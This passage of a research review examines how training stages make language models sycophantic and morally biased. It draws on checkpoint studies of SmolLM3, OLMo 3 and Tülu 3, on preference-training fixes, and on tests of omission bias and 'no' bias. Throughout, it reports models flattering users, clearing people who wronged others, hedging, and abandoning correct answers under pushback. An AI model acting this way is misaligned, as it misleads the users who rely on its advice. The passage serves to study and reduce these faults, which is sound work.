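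The problem predates the update, since the version of GPT-4o that cleared both narrators in 40% of Reddit pairs dates from November 2024. The version that OpenAI restored had also been trained with reinforcement learning, and OpenAI says one of the reward signals used in that training had been restraining sycophancy. The update therefore shows that changing what a model is rewarded for can make it more flattering, but not that every form of preference training does.

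### Preference training as a remedy

Cheng, Yu and colleagues have since used preference training to reduce flattery. They built comparisons from their own test material, marking as preferred whichever response matched the human commenters in offering or withholding validation, and trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on them with DPO. Before training, on posts where the user was at fault, the model offered validation 58 percentage points more often than people did. After training, it did so 3 points less often than people did. Similar training on indirectness cut the gap between the model and people from 75 points to 11, but training on framing had almost no effect.

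That approach needs human replies for the model to copy. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that has the model simulate the people affected. For each conflict, a frozen copy of the model lists people other than the user who have something at stake, and keeps the three most relevant. The model being trained writes ten responses, some of them from those people's points of view. The frozen copy then judges whether each of the three, and the user, would accept or veto each response. Responses that all four accept are ranked above those that anyone vetoes, and a variant of DPO trains the model on the resulting pairs.

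In the birthday dinner case, the friend would presumably veto "you did nothing wrong", while the user might accept a frank answer if it was kind enough. Shapira and colleagues' penalty was difficult to apply to moral questions because someone had to label the user as mistaken beforehand, and this approach doesn't require that.

The method reduced how often Qwen3-8B, a small open model, sided with Reddit posters judged to be in the wrong, from 75.0% to 34.1%. The share of pairs in which the model cleared both narrators fell from 62.9% to 26.6%. Among replies that took a clear position on a stated intent to do something harmful, the share endorsing it fell from 34.4% to 3.4%.

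Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained a model to stay neutral, and it avoided taking a position on almost every harmful statement. When a user admitted to cheating on a girlfriend, it replied that the user's feelings were valid and that everyone goes through tough times. The researchers argue that users may interpret such a reply as approval, as people did with neutral replies in the *Science* experiments. Training a model not to endorse harmful behavior openly can thus produce hedged replies that have much the same effect as endorsement.

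The pluralistic method has the opposite risk. On the ordinary Reddit posts, it made the model more likely to blame people whom the forum had cleared. On the paired stories, the trained model blamed both narrators in roughly a quarter of the pairs and cleared both in about another quarter, so fewer than half can have ended with one person cleared and the other blamed. The trained model still made fewer errors overall than the alternatives on the ordinary posts, but some of its improvement came from wrongly clearing fewer people while wrongly blaming more.

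The veto may be part of the reason. It works well when the user has wronged someone, but a person who has wronged the user can also object to being blamed. If the woman really had been ill on the night of the dinner, a simulated friend who was still angry might veto the answer that correctly cleared her. The simulation may also rely on stereotypes about how parents, partners or bosses react, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge.

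Their results suggest that preference training doesn't inevitably make models flatter people. They are less reassuring about training on human approval, because the preferences came from simulated people whose interests differed from the user's. The researchers didn't test how real users would rate the new advice. If users rated it lower, as participants in the *Science* experiments did with criticism, further training on their ratings could make the model flatter them again.

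## Moral sycophancy before and after preference training in three open models

OpenAI's faulty update changed a model that had already been through preference training. Yang and colleagues isolated that stage by comparing checkpoints from just before and just after it in three families of small open models. They tested Hugging Face's SmolLM3 at 3 billion parameters, and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 3 at 7 billion and Tülu 3 at 8 billion.

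Each family starts from a base model, which has only learned to continue text. Tülu 3's base model is Meta's Llama 3.1. After imitation training, the developers used DPO for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 and a similar method called APO for SmolLM3. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 then went through reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded answers a program can check, such as solutions to math problems. The developers also published most of the training data, so Yang and colleagues could investigate both when the models became sycophantic and which data might have made them so.

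They ran three tests on every checkpoint. The first, SycEval, has 500 math questions and 500 medical ones. After each correct answer, the model receives eight false rebuttals, some with invented expert credentials or citations, and the score is the share of rebuttals that lead it to a wrong answer. In the second, a set of opinion questions from Anthropic, users describe themselves and their beliefs, then ask whether the model agrees with a claim about philosophy, politics or language research. The score is the share of responses that side with the user, so 50% is neutral. The third is ELEPHANT, the benchmark built partly from Reddit conflicts.

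### Little change on average

The table shows each score, in percent, after imitation and then after preference training.

| | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer (SycEval) | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Shares the user's opinion | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Flatters or hedges (ELEPHANT average) | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

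In every comparison, the imitation-trained model's sycophancy score was at least 92% of the preference-trained model's. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, and lowered it in four others. The average change over all nine was an increase of 0.3 points. Scores should have risen much more if preference training were the main source of sycophancy.

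The 92% figure slightly understates the importance of preference training because it is based on Tülu 3's opinion score, on which a model with no leaning would score 50%. Measured from that baseline, imitation still accounts for most (83%) of the preference-trained model's leaning toward the user.

OLMo 3's opinion score rose by 11.7 points in the final reinforcement learning stage, the largest increase after imitation training. This suggests that a model can become more agreeable without any training on preferences.

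### Larger changes in moral verdicts

ELEPHANT's average combines four measures but leaves out two that are important here: the forced verdicts, and hedging in replies to users whom the Reddit forum had blamed. Yang and colleagues report both separately, and both changed more than the average did.

| | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clears both sides of a conflict | 71.0 → 47.0 | 81.1 → 87.6 | 97.5 → 99.4 | |
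| Clears a user the forum blamed | 81.7 → 54.2 | 88.4 → 90.6 | 95.2 → 99.1 | |
| Validates a blamed user | 61.4 → 51.7 | 74.0 → 87.6 | 55.6 → 51.1 | 6.7 |
| Hedges with a blamed user | 73.0 → 69.2 | 65.8 → 83.9 | 67.2 → 82.8 | 4.2 |
| Accepts a blamed user's framing | 89.0 → 90.0 | 87.7 → 70.5 | 92.5 → 91.0 | 64.6 |

After preference training, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 were more likely to clear both sides, while SmolLM3 was much less likely to. Before rounding, hedging with blamed users rose by 18.1 points in OLMo 3 and 15.7 in Tülu 3, and fell by 3.9 in SmolLM3. In OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, the share of these users who got clear guidance fell from about a third to about a sixth. The headline average doesn't include this loss, which is substantial for someone who has wronged a friend and wants to know what to do.

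OLMo 3 also shows that these faults don't always increase or decrease together. After preference training, it more often validated users who had been blamed, and it hedged more, but it questioned their account of events far more often.

Tülu 3's verdicts changed more than its score suggests, because the score was already close to its maximum. The model found the blamed user at fault in 4.8% of posts after imitation and 0.8% after preference training, so five in six of its remaining correct verdicts disappeared. But a model that answers "not at fault" almost every time may be giving that answer regardless of the story. Yang and colleagues conclude this about the base models. OLMo 3's base model cleared both sides in 98.6% of pairs and SmolLM3's in 0.1%, and neither figure reflects a judgment about the stories. The same could be true of Tülu 3 at every stage. For Tülu 3, the hedging figures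 are better evidence because they come from ordinary replies.

Missing verdicts may explain part of SmolLM3's large improvement. The preference-trained checkpoint gave no readable verdict on 17.4% of the posts with a blamed user, up from 10.9%, and Yang and colleagues counted a missing verdict as not sycophantic. This can't explain the whole drop in sycophancy, though. Even if the model had cleared the user in every one of those posts, its sycophancy rate would have been 71.6%, well below the earlier 81.7%.

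The released model lost some of this improvement. The developers found that SmolLM3 had become worse at handling long documents, mainly because of a training stage before imitation, so they blended the preference-trained model with an earlier checkpoint that handled them well, in a ratio of nine to one (Hugging Face, *SmolLM3*, 2025). The blended model cleared both sides in 60.5% of pairs, up from 47.0%, although the earlier checkpoint on its own did so in only 0.3%. A small model's moral verdicts can evidently shift by more than ten percentage points for reasons unrelated to anyone's approval.

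Hugging Face used Tülu 3's preference dataset to train SmolLM3's ordinary mode, which answers without first writing out its reasoning and is the mode Yang and colleagues tested. Undeserved acquittals rose in one model after training on this data and fell steeply in the other. This isn't a controlled test, because the training methods differed and SmolLM3 also received extra preference comparisons for its reasoning mode. But the result fits the theory of amplification, in which the effect of a preference depends on both what the raters like and what the starting policy tends to say.

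### Whom the models imitated

The right-hand column of the table complicates the result. GPT-4o applied the same criteria to human replies and classified 6.7% of them as validating blamed users. The imitation-trained models validated blamed users in 55.6% to 74.0% of their replies, eight to eleven times as often, so they were not simply copying ordinary people's answers.

These replies are a harsh baseline because they come from a forum that had already voted against the poster. But the gap is also wide on general requests for advice, without such a vote. People validated the asker in 19.3% of replies, while the imitation-trained models did so in 64.9% to 83.9%.

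Some of the gap existed before imitation began. The base models' coherent replies validated the asker in 37% to 47% of general requests for advice and 14% to 20% of posts where the user had been blamed. These figures are rough because Yang and colleagues discarded more than half of the base models' replies as incoherent or off the point. Most of the remaining increase came with imitation, plausibly because of the data the models imitated.

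Much of that data came from other chatbots. *Tulu 3* (2024) lists about 939,000 prompts for the imitation stage. For general conversation, it used 100,000 from users' chats with GPT-4, compared with 9,500 from a collection by expert workers and about 7,100 from one by volunteers. Hugging Face had Qwen3-32B, a larger open model, write some of SmolLM3's examples. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the models behind such data had also been through preference training, and that their study can't detect this earlier influence.

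Suppose a company's model starts out flattering blamed users 7% of the time, as people do, and its raters have the mild taste for flattery from the earlier worked example. At β = 6, optimization raises the model's rate to about 60%. A second developer then trains a new model to imitate the first one's answers, and it flatters 60% of the time before any preference training. If the second developer's own preference training changes little, researchers who compare that model's checkpoints will attribute nearly all the flattery to imitation, although the entire increase over the human rate came from optimizing the first model for approval.

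Nobody has shown that this happened. GPT-4 could have learned to reassure people from its own example answers, which its developer may have written in a supportive style. In a preliminary check, Yang and colleagues found that a collection of human preferences activated the internal pattern they associate with sycophancy less strongly than either the imitation data or the preference data did, in all three model families. This is consistent with chatbots having passed the trait on, but it doesn't show how the chatbots acquired it.

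This also weakens Yang and colleagues' broader argument that developers' choices of training data may be more responsible for sycophancy than users' preferences are. If the chosen data came from models trained to please users, those preferences also contributed to the sycophancy.

### Whose preferences the training used

People's approval played little direct part in the preference stage either. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Allen Institute assembled OLMo 3's 260,000 comparisons. For 125,000 of them, nobody judged the answers. Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one, on the assumption that the larger model's would be better. GPT-4.1 picked the winners for another 125,000. A GPT model also judged the pairs for Tülu 3, and SmolLM3's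 preference training combined Tülu 3's data with new pairs from the two Qwen models.

Yang and colleagues therefore compared training models to imitate chatbots' answers with training them to prefer some chatbots' answers to others. Human raters' blind spots could have affected either stage only indirectly, through what the chatbots had learned.

*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that further training the family's reasoning model to imitate a larger model's answers made its performance worse, while training it to prefer those answers to a weaker model's improved it. But Blank and colleagues found that this contrast between stronger and weaker models' answers can also teach a model to give in to users.

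Blank and colleagues asked 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions that every model they studied could answer correctly, then challenged each answer in eleven ways, from "Are you sure?" to an angry demand for a correction. OLMo 3 abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time after imitation training and 32% after preference training. When they instead continued imitation training on only the preferred answers, the increase was less than half as large. This comparison of the two methods is more controlled than one based on checkpoints alone, because the starting model, prompts and preferred answers were the same.

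The increase seems to have come from differences between the models that wrote the answers. Qwen3-32B gave in to challenges 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Training only on pairs of their answers produced a model that gave in 35% of the time. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers lowered that rate to 0.6%. Across fifteen versions with different pairs of models, the ratio between the two models' rates accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in how often the trained model gave in.

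This happened even though the judge did not favor answers that agreed with the user. The preferred answers endorsed the user's stance in 5.9% of cases, compared with 6.4% for the rejected ones. When exactly one of the two answers endorsed a user's false premise, it was the preferred one only 10.6% of the time. Preference training can therefore amplify a fault that is hardly visible in any single comparison, so checking the comparisons for flattery, as in the studies of human preference data, may not be enough.

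The result depends on the preference data. Tülu 3's official preference training slightly reduced the same behavior, and the rate more than doubled only when Blank and colleagues replaced that data with pairs like OLMo 3's. They also tested only factual questions, and a model that gives up a correct answer about chemistry when challenged won't necessarily tell a user that lying to a friend was fine.

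### Why studies of training stages disagree

Blank and colleagues found that preference training made OLMo 3 nearly three times as likely to give up a correct answer. On SycEval, which measures the same behavior, Yang and colleagues found an increase of only 3.3 points. The increase may be smaller partly because SycEval's rebuttals name a specific wrong answer and often support it with invented evidence, so the model already gave in about 60% of the time after imitation training.

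SycEval also delivers half its rebuttals before the model has answered. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, show that yielding at that point is a different behavior from dropping an answer after an objection, and that the two have different origins. They tested 13 checkpoints, including Tülu 3's, on multiple-choice questions. Every base model favored an answer that someone in the prompt had suggested, and favored it more strongly if that person was a professor. When a user objected to an answer without offering another, base models mostly kept it, but every checkpoint with later training dropped it more often than its base model did. That includes checkpoints trained only by imitation, so preference training isn't needed to produce this second behavior. A score that pools the two behaviors can hide a change in one of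 them.

In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) studied moral questions in the same way, using 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of models. In one story, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. They wrote the model's first verdict themselves, either "wrong" or "acceptable", then had the user state the opposite opinion and asked the model again. They counted any change of verdict, whether it made the answer worse or better.

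Most of the models changed their verdicts readily even before post-training, the stages that turn a base model into an assistant. In OLMo 3, a user's disagreement raised the chance of a reversal by 24 points at the end of the main pretraining stage, and by 59 points soon after the developers added instructions and answers to the training text. Across 29 lines of models, the effect typically differed by 11 points between the base model and the released one, in either direction. This supports Yang and colleagues' main finding with many more models and with moral questions.

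However, later training strongly influenced which stories made a model give in. Meta's assistant and Hermes 3, from another developer, were both built from the same Llama 3.1 base model. In the peanut story, the user's disagreement raised the chance of a reversal from 49% to 60% in Meta's assistant and from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3. Huang and Cai also tried to predict which stories would most affect the released OLMo 3 model, after allowing for verdicts that were unstable without any pressure. Using the imitation checkpoint removed 53% of the remaining error, and using the preference-trained checkpoint removed 92%. Preference training may therefore change which users get bad advice even when it leaves a model's average tendency to give in unchanged.

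### Looking for sycophancy inside the models

Yang and colleagues also tried to trace sycophancy to particular training data. They recorded each final model's internal activity on 450 opinion questions, once with the answer that agreed with the user and once with the other answer. The average difference between the two gave them a "direction", a pattern of activity associated with agreeing. Adding this pattern to the models' activity raised SmolLM3's sycophancy, as scored by another language model on a 100-point scale, from 23.0 to 49.5 and Tülu 3's from 21.5 to 41.8. OLMo 3's score hardly changed, going from 27.2 to 28.0.

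Yang and colleagues then measured how strongly samples of the training data activated the pattern. On average, imitation and preference data scored similarly in SmolLM3, imitation data scored higher in Tülu 3, and preference data scored higher in OLMo 3. But the models were trained on between 7 and 43 times as many examples during imitation, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each family all came from that stage. The researchers take this as a sign that most exposure to sycophancy happens during imitation.

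Counting examples is a poor way to compare the two stages, because preference training learns from the difference between two answers. In all three families, the preferred answers activated the pattern more than the rejected ones, so preference training was pushing toward it. Blank and colleagues also found that it took at least 75,000 pairs to reproduce OLMo 3's full increase in giving way, which is a lot of preference data but far less than the 2.15 million examples in the model's imitation stage.

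It is also unclear how much the pattern reflects flattery. OLMo 3's highest-scoring dataset consists of math problems, such as one about a beef farmer named Mr. Johnson. Yang and colleagues note that high-scoring examples tend to name individuals and use cheerful words. The pattern may partly reflect a friendly, personal tone, which would make it weak evidence about where models learn to excuse people.

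### Which version of the claim survives

The study is strong evidence against the common explanation that assistants side with users because preference training taught them to. Before that training, the three models already cleared both parties in 71% to 98% of conflicts, and the training made one of them considerably less lenient. The exact figures may not hold for much larger models or for developers who optimize harder. The study also compares only one preference-trained checkpoint per family with the one before it, so it can't show whether stronger optimization would have increased sycophancy.

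This comparison does little to test the narrower claim that optimizing for people's approval magnifies errors the raters share. That claim concerns a model that first copies people and then learns from their choices, and none of the three models did much of either. A direct test would have to start from a model trained on answers that people wrote without a chatbot's help.

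## Choosing inaction and answering no in moral dilemmas

Raters might share other weaknesses besides a taste for reassurance. People tend to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm allowed by doing nothing. Psychologists call this omission bias, and it can lead a parent to refuse a vaccine even when the disease is more dangerous. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that chatbots have this bias more strongly than people do. Most of the chatbots also had a bias toward answering "no" that people don't have, so their advice could reverse when the question was worded the opposite way.

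In the first of four studies, 285 people from a representative US sample and four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) considered 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people in the nine that set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water during a drought. In the other 13, which set costs and benefits against a moral rule in cases such as assisted suicide or whistleblowing, the models usually endorsed doing nothing. They preferred inaction whether or not acting broke a rule, as Dolan reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (2025), so rule-following does not fully explain the preference.

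The second study, with 474 people, reworded the dilemmas. It found the omission bias again and revealed the bias toward answering "no". The third, with 491 people, found both biases in the models' answers to everyday conflicts adapted from Reddit.

### Telling the two biases apart

In an example from 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, you are in an important phone meeting when your roommate has a serious problem. If a model answers "no" to "Do you leave the meeting to go and help?", that means you should stay. If it also answers "no" when asked whether you should stay rather than help, that means you should leave. Neither concern for the roommate nor a preference for inaction can explain both answers.

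Now suppose the meeting hasn't started and the roommate is sitting next to you. Helping her means staying where you are, and joining the meeting requires action. The table shows how three imaginary advisers would answer.

| Situation | Question | Always helps | Only omission bias | Only "no" bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the meeting | Do you leave to help? | Yes | No | No |
| In the meeting | Do you stay rather than help? | No | Yes | No |
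| With the roommate | Do you go to the meeting? | No | No | No |
| With the roommate | Do you stay and help? | Yes | Yes | No |

An adviser who answers "no" in the first and third rows could have either bias. Only the second and fourth rows reveal which.

Reversing the question in the Reddit dilemmas produced an average gap of 4.6 percentage points between people's "yes" and "no" answers, according to 404 Media, compared with 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models. In questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models did the same when it required action, but chose it 99.25% of the time when it required none.

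People showed no omission bias on those questions for the models to amplify, and Dolan writes that participants in the third study showed neither bias. The word "amplified" therefore describes the models' omission bias better in the first two studies than in the third.

### Which error training for approval would magnify

The argument about approval predicts the first kind of error. If raters share a mild omission bias, they may slightly prefer advice not to act. Suppose an AI advises inaction half the time and raters choose that advice in 55% of comparisons. In the simplified model used earlier, optimization at β = 10 would raise the share of advice favoring inaction to about 88%.

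The argument doesn't predict a bias toward answering "no", because raters don't share that bias and so can't pass it on. Preference training could still produce it indirectly. Raters often reward a model for refusing dangerous requests, and the model might overgeneralize and reject whatever anyone proposes. Better-informed raters might not prevent this.

Even for omission bias, the evidence doesn't establish whether training for approval would amplify the error. Cheung and colleagues recorded what people would decide, which a model would learn by imitating them. Training for approval depends on which advice people prefer to receive, and someone who would hesitate to act may still admire advice to act. In the preference data described earlier, raters slightly favored indirect replies, but a vague reply is different from clear advice to do nothing.

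Maier, quoted by Dolan, mentions another study in which people rated language models' advice as slightly more moral and trustworthy than an expert ethicist's. So these biases don't seem to stop people from approving of chatbots' advice, but the ratings don't show that people like the advice because it is cautious.

### Llama with and without chatbot training

To find the source of the biases, the fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the pretrained model, Meta's chatbot, and Centaur, which researchers had trained on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. Dolan reports that the chatbot showed strong omission and "no" biases but the other two did not.

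Centaur shows that further training doesn't inevitably produce these biases. It also learned by imitation, from choices people made. Cheung and colleagues concluded that the biases probably come from fine-tuning models for use as chatbots. In a passage that 404 Media quotes, they warn that the preferences and intuitions of laypeople and developers "can be a bad guide to moral AI".

But the study can't show whether imitation or preference training was responsible, because Meta's chatbot had been through both and the study tested no checkpoint from between them. Centaur's results don't settle the question, because Centaur was trained to copy people's choices in experiments, not example answers written for an assistant. Those example answers could have taught the chatbot to be cautious before preference training began. The pretrained model's result is also hard to interpret, since a model that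 answered at random would show neither bias.

Yang and colleagues' checkpoints from before and after preference training would allow a better test, but their study covered sycophancy and hedging, not omission bias.

Maier also concludes, more modestly, that people's ratings of answers are "insufficient to detect and avoid problematic biases". This holds whichever stage causes the biases. A rater who sees a model advise against leaving the meeting cannot know that it would also have advised against staying.

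### Stronger preferences than people's in driving dilemmas

Language models show a similar exaggeration in the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked people whom a driverless car should spare when its brakes fail. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, gave such dilemmas to four models, whose choices tended to be more uncompromising than people's. bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, extended the test to 52 models. They calculated how much each characteristic changed the chance of being spared, on a scale from −1 to 1. People's preferences for sparing humans over pets and for sparing the larger group each scored about 0.6, while GPT-4's scored above 0.9. GPT-4's preference for sparing women over men was 0.4, compared with 0.1 for people.

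This looks like a majority preference turning into a nearly universal practice, but the human score averages over people who disagree. If 80% of people always spared the larger group and 20% always spared the smaller one, their average score would be 0.6. A model that always followed the majority would score 1. Training for approval could have this effect, but so could anything else that makes a model settle on the most common answer, and sparing more lives is hardly a moral error.

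Some models reversed certain human preferences instead of strengthening them. People slightly preferred to spare the physically fit and those of higher social status. Claude 3 Opus and two related models favored the less fit and those of lower status, and even GPT-4 slightly favored the less fit. Amplifying the public's preferences would not reverse them, so developers' choices or other parts of training probably influenced these results.

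### Verdicts that change with the labels

Some of these apparent preferences may not be moral judgments. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, reproduced Takemoto's results for a small version of Llama 2 using 50,000 driving dilemmas, then renamed the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". With the new labels, the model almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer. Its measured preferences, such as favoring intervening over letting the car continue, almost entirely reversed.

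Oh and Demberg also found that Takemoto's method distributed the characteristics unevenly between the labels. If the second option spared young people more often, a model that always picked it would appear to value youth. When they balanced the scenarios, some models showed no significant preference on several characteristics.

This objection is serious for results from small, older models. It is weaker for GPT-4's scores above 0.9, because a model that chose by label alone could score that high only if, for example, humans nearly always chose the same label.

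The question format could also explain part of the lean toward "no", which also appears outside moral questions. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models about legal texts, for instance whether a contract clause was valid. In English, the models answered negatively more often when asked yes-or-no questions than when choosing between two named options. Braun concluded that the models were biased toward the word "no" itself, regardless of what it meant.

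Braun's counts suggest that the models leaned toward rejecting the option they were asked about, even when that meant saying "yes". When the question named both options, the smallest Llama model picked the second, such as "void", 479 times. It gave the equivalent answer 1,391 times when that meant saying "no" to the first option, and 2,004 times when that meant saying "yes", it *disagreed* with the first option. All five models shifted in the same direction under both wordings. German and Polish questions produced no clear pattern.

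### Tests on newer models

The roommate questions can't separate a dislike of proposals from a preference for the word "no", because rejecting a proposal always means saying "no". *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated the two using 20 dilemmas, nearly all copied word for word from Cheung and colleagues' materials. Ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judged the dilemmas in about 1.35 million trials.

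Some models were still extremely biased toward one answer. On a scale from −1 (always "no") to +1 (always "yes"), Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 without reasoning first. Reasoning brought its score 0.70 closer to zero. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored −0.08 without reasoning, too close to zero to count as a bias.

Changing the order of the options and replacing "yes" and "no" with letters showed that most of Sonnet 4.5's score (−0.70) came from a bias toward the word "no", and the rest from a bias toward the last option. When the model answered with letters, it had no clear tendency to reject proposals. Its bias was mainly about wording, so it is a poor example of a moral error that raters might have approved.

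Luna had the opposite problem. With letters, it leaned toward approving what it was asked about, by 0.42. This lean fell to 0.13 or less when Huang reversed the whole question, as Cheung and colleagues had done, instead of changing "approve" to "oppose".

Huang also had the models state a decision in their own words, and 97.5% of the replies committed to a course of action. These decisions largely matched their ratings on numerical scales. The format effects therefore don't mean that the models had no moral views, and a user who asks an open question may get more consistent advice than the yes-or-no tests suggest.

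*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test of omission bias. In one of its 218 dilemmas, a driver has hit a deer and badly injured it, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend waits for the driver's word. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer unless told to stop. Answering "no" both times lets the deer suffer in the first version and die quickly in the second.

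Across 13 models, the share of dilemmas in which a model answered "no" to both versions ranged from 6% for GPT-4o to 55% for a small Gemma model. In each of the three model families that Lee and colleagues tested at two sizes, the larger model did this less often. In Llama 3.1, the rate was 49% for the smaller model and 11% for the larger one.

These figures probably overstate how often the problem arises, because Lee and colleagues kept only dilemmas on which simulated philosophers disagreed. Across eight of the models, the average rate was 30% on those dilemmas but about 17% on a random sample of the full set. The study also had no human participants, so it can't show that the models' bias exceeds people's.

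Inaction always meant answering "no", as in the first and third rows of the roommate table, so the test can't distinguish omission bias from a tendency to answer "no". Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" to both versions in only 18% of the dilemmas, surprisingly low for a model that almost always answered "no" in Huang's test. The dilemmas and settings differed, but the contrast suggests that its tendency to answer "no" depends heavily on how the question is asked.

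Prompting also made a large difference. When Lee and colleagues asked the eight models to think step by step, the average rate of double "no" answers fell from 30% to 14%, but the rate of answering "yes" to both versions, which is equally contradictory, rose from 6% to 14%. Asking for a tentative answer first and then the best case against it raised the rate of double "no" answers to 40%, perhaps because the models went on to defend their first reaction.

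## Moral language that people rate highly

An answer can also win approval by sounding virtuous, as when Anthropic's over-trained models added stock phrases of care in 2022. Virtue signaling differs from the validation people liked in advice about their own conflicts because it makes the adviser look good rather than the user. An adviser could tell the woman who cancelled on her friend that it deeply values honesty and human dignity, then give her advice no better than a plainer adviser's.

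Training for approval will make the advice itself worse only if raters like moral language enough to choose worse advice that contains it. Several experiments have measured how people rate chatbots' moral writing when they don't know who wrote it.

### GPT-4 against undergraduates

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, surveyed a representative sample of 299 US adults, 286 of whom passed the attention checks. Participants compared ten pairs of short explanations of why an act was or wasn't wrong. The acts ranged from robbing a man at gunpoint to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. In each pair, an undergraduate wrote one explanation and GPT-4 wrote the other. The researchers picked the best student explanations from 68 writers but used GPT-4's first attempt each time. Before being told, only seven participants guessed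 that some of the writers weren't human.

For each pair of explanations, one by GPT-4 and one by a student, participants picked the one that showed more of each of ten qualities or stated no preference. GPT-4's lead on a quality is the number of pairs in which a participant favored GPT-4 minus the number in which they favored the student, with a maximum of ten. The lead averaged 3.0 for intelligence, 2.4 for rationality, 1.5 for trustworthiness, 1.2 for virtue and zero for compassion.

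These participants seem to have been impressed mainly by how clever the explanations sounded, and may have inferred from this that the writers were virtuous. If they had been responding to moral display, the largest leads should have been on virtue and compassion, which they were not.

The experiment can't separate better reasoning from more appealing style. For example, the student and GPT-4 both condemned the robbery, but the student wrote that the robber had "hurt an innocent man", while GPT-4 mentioned the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy". That may be a better reason, or only a more formal way to put the same one. GPT-4's explanations were also longer, averaging 405 characters compared with 324. Once participants knew that a computer had written one explanation in each pair, 80% of them identified it more than half the time, and 70% said the two differed in word choice.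 Aharoni and colleagues acknowledge that style and content are hard to separate, since readers use wording to judge meaning.

A reply in the same journal, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes GPT-4's advantage to style. If that is right, people rewarded presentation. But a formal style is different from a display of virtue, and either can occur without bad judgment behind it.

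### GPT-4o against a professional ethicist

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) also compared GPT-4o with a more demanding competitor than undergraduates, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* advice column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and judged GPT-4o's more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that such findings call for caution, given how difficult the column's questions are.

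Raters judged each piece of advice as a whole, so these scores can't separate reasoning from style either. They also can't show whether GPT-4o's advice was better, because the only standard was the raters' opinion. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) points out that GPT-4o's training data partly overlaps in time with the columns, so the model may have learned from some of them.

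Meincke and colleagues avoided that problem by using 20 dilemmas that the *Times* published after the release of their model, GPT-4. They also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example, to make the two styles more alike. In a pilot study, participants who chose between the two answers without knowing the sources preferred GPT-4's 57% of the time. Members of the public did so 59.6% of the time, a panel of academics and clergy 55.5%, and business students 51.3%. The panel chose GPT-4's answers slightly less often than the public did, but only 11 of them made these choices, too few to show whether people trained in ethics are less impressed by virtuous language.

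The main study randomly divided 642 people into three groups. In the first, people chose an adviser before seeing any advice, and picked the AI for 27.4% of dilemmas. In the second, people read both answers with their sources labeled and preferred GPT-4's 46.8% of the time. In the third, they read the same answers without labels and preferred GPT-4's 53.7% of the time. Labeling the sources lowered the preference for GPT-4 by about seven points, roughly twice its margin above 50% without labels. *A moral Turing test* reports a similar effect, in which people agreed more with explanations they believed a person had written, regardless of who had actually written them.

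This is the best controlled of the three comparisons, but one example reply can't remove every difference between two writers' styles. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that their participants judged the advice and its delivery together, and recommend separating the two in future work. They also asked participants which answer was more useful, not which was morally better.

People don't always seem to reward lofty language. On four dilemmas, people who read the labeled answers chose the AI less often than people who hadn't read any. These dilemmas, including one about moving someone's unattended beach gear, were less emotional than the others. Appiah had given clear instructions, while GPT-4's advice was more abstract.

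Neither Aharoni and colleagues nor Meincke and colleagues report testing whether moral or positive words predicted the ratings. Even a small effect of such words would matter in training. If moral display alone made an answer win 53.7% of comparisons, optimization at β = 10 in the simplified model used earlier would raise the share of answers containing it from 20% to about 52%.

### Advice that works without reasons

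Chatbots usually give reasons for their moral advice, and those reasons might be what persuades people. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) tested this with 1,269 people. Participants read advice that ChatGPT had written in December 2022, either for or against sacrificing one person to save five. They then judged whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that will otherwise kill five people. Some saw only ChatGPT's recommendation, and others also saw its argument. The researchers attributed the advice either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed "moral advisor". The table shows how many participants judged it right to push the stranger.

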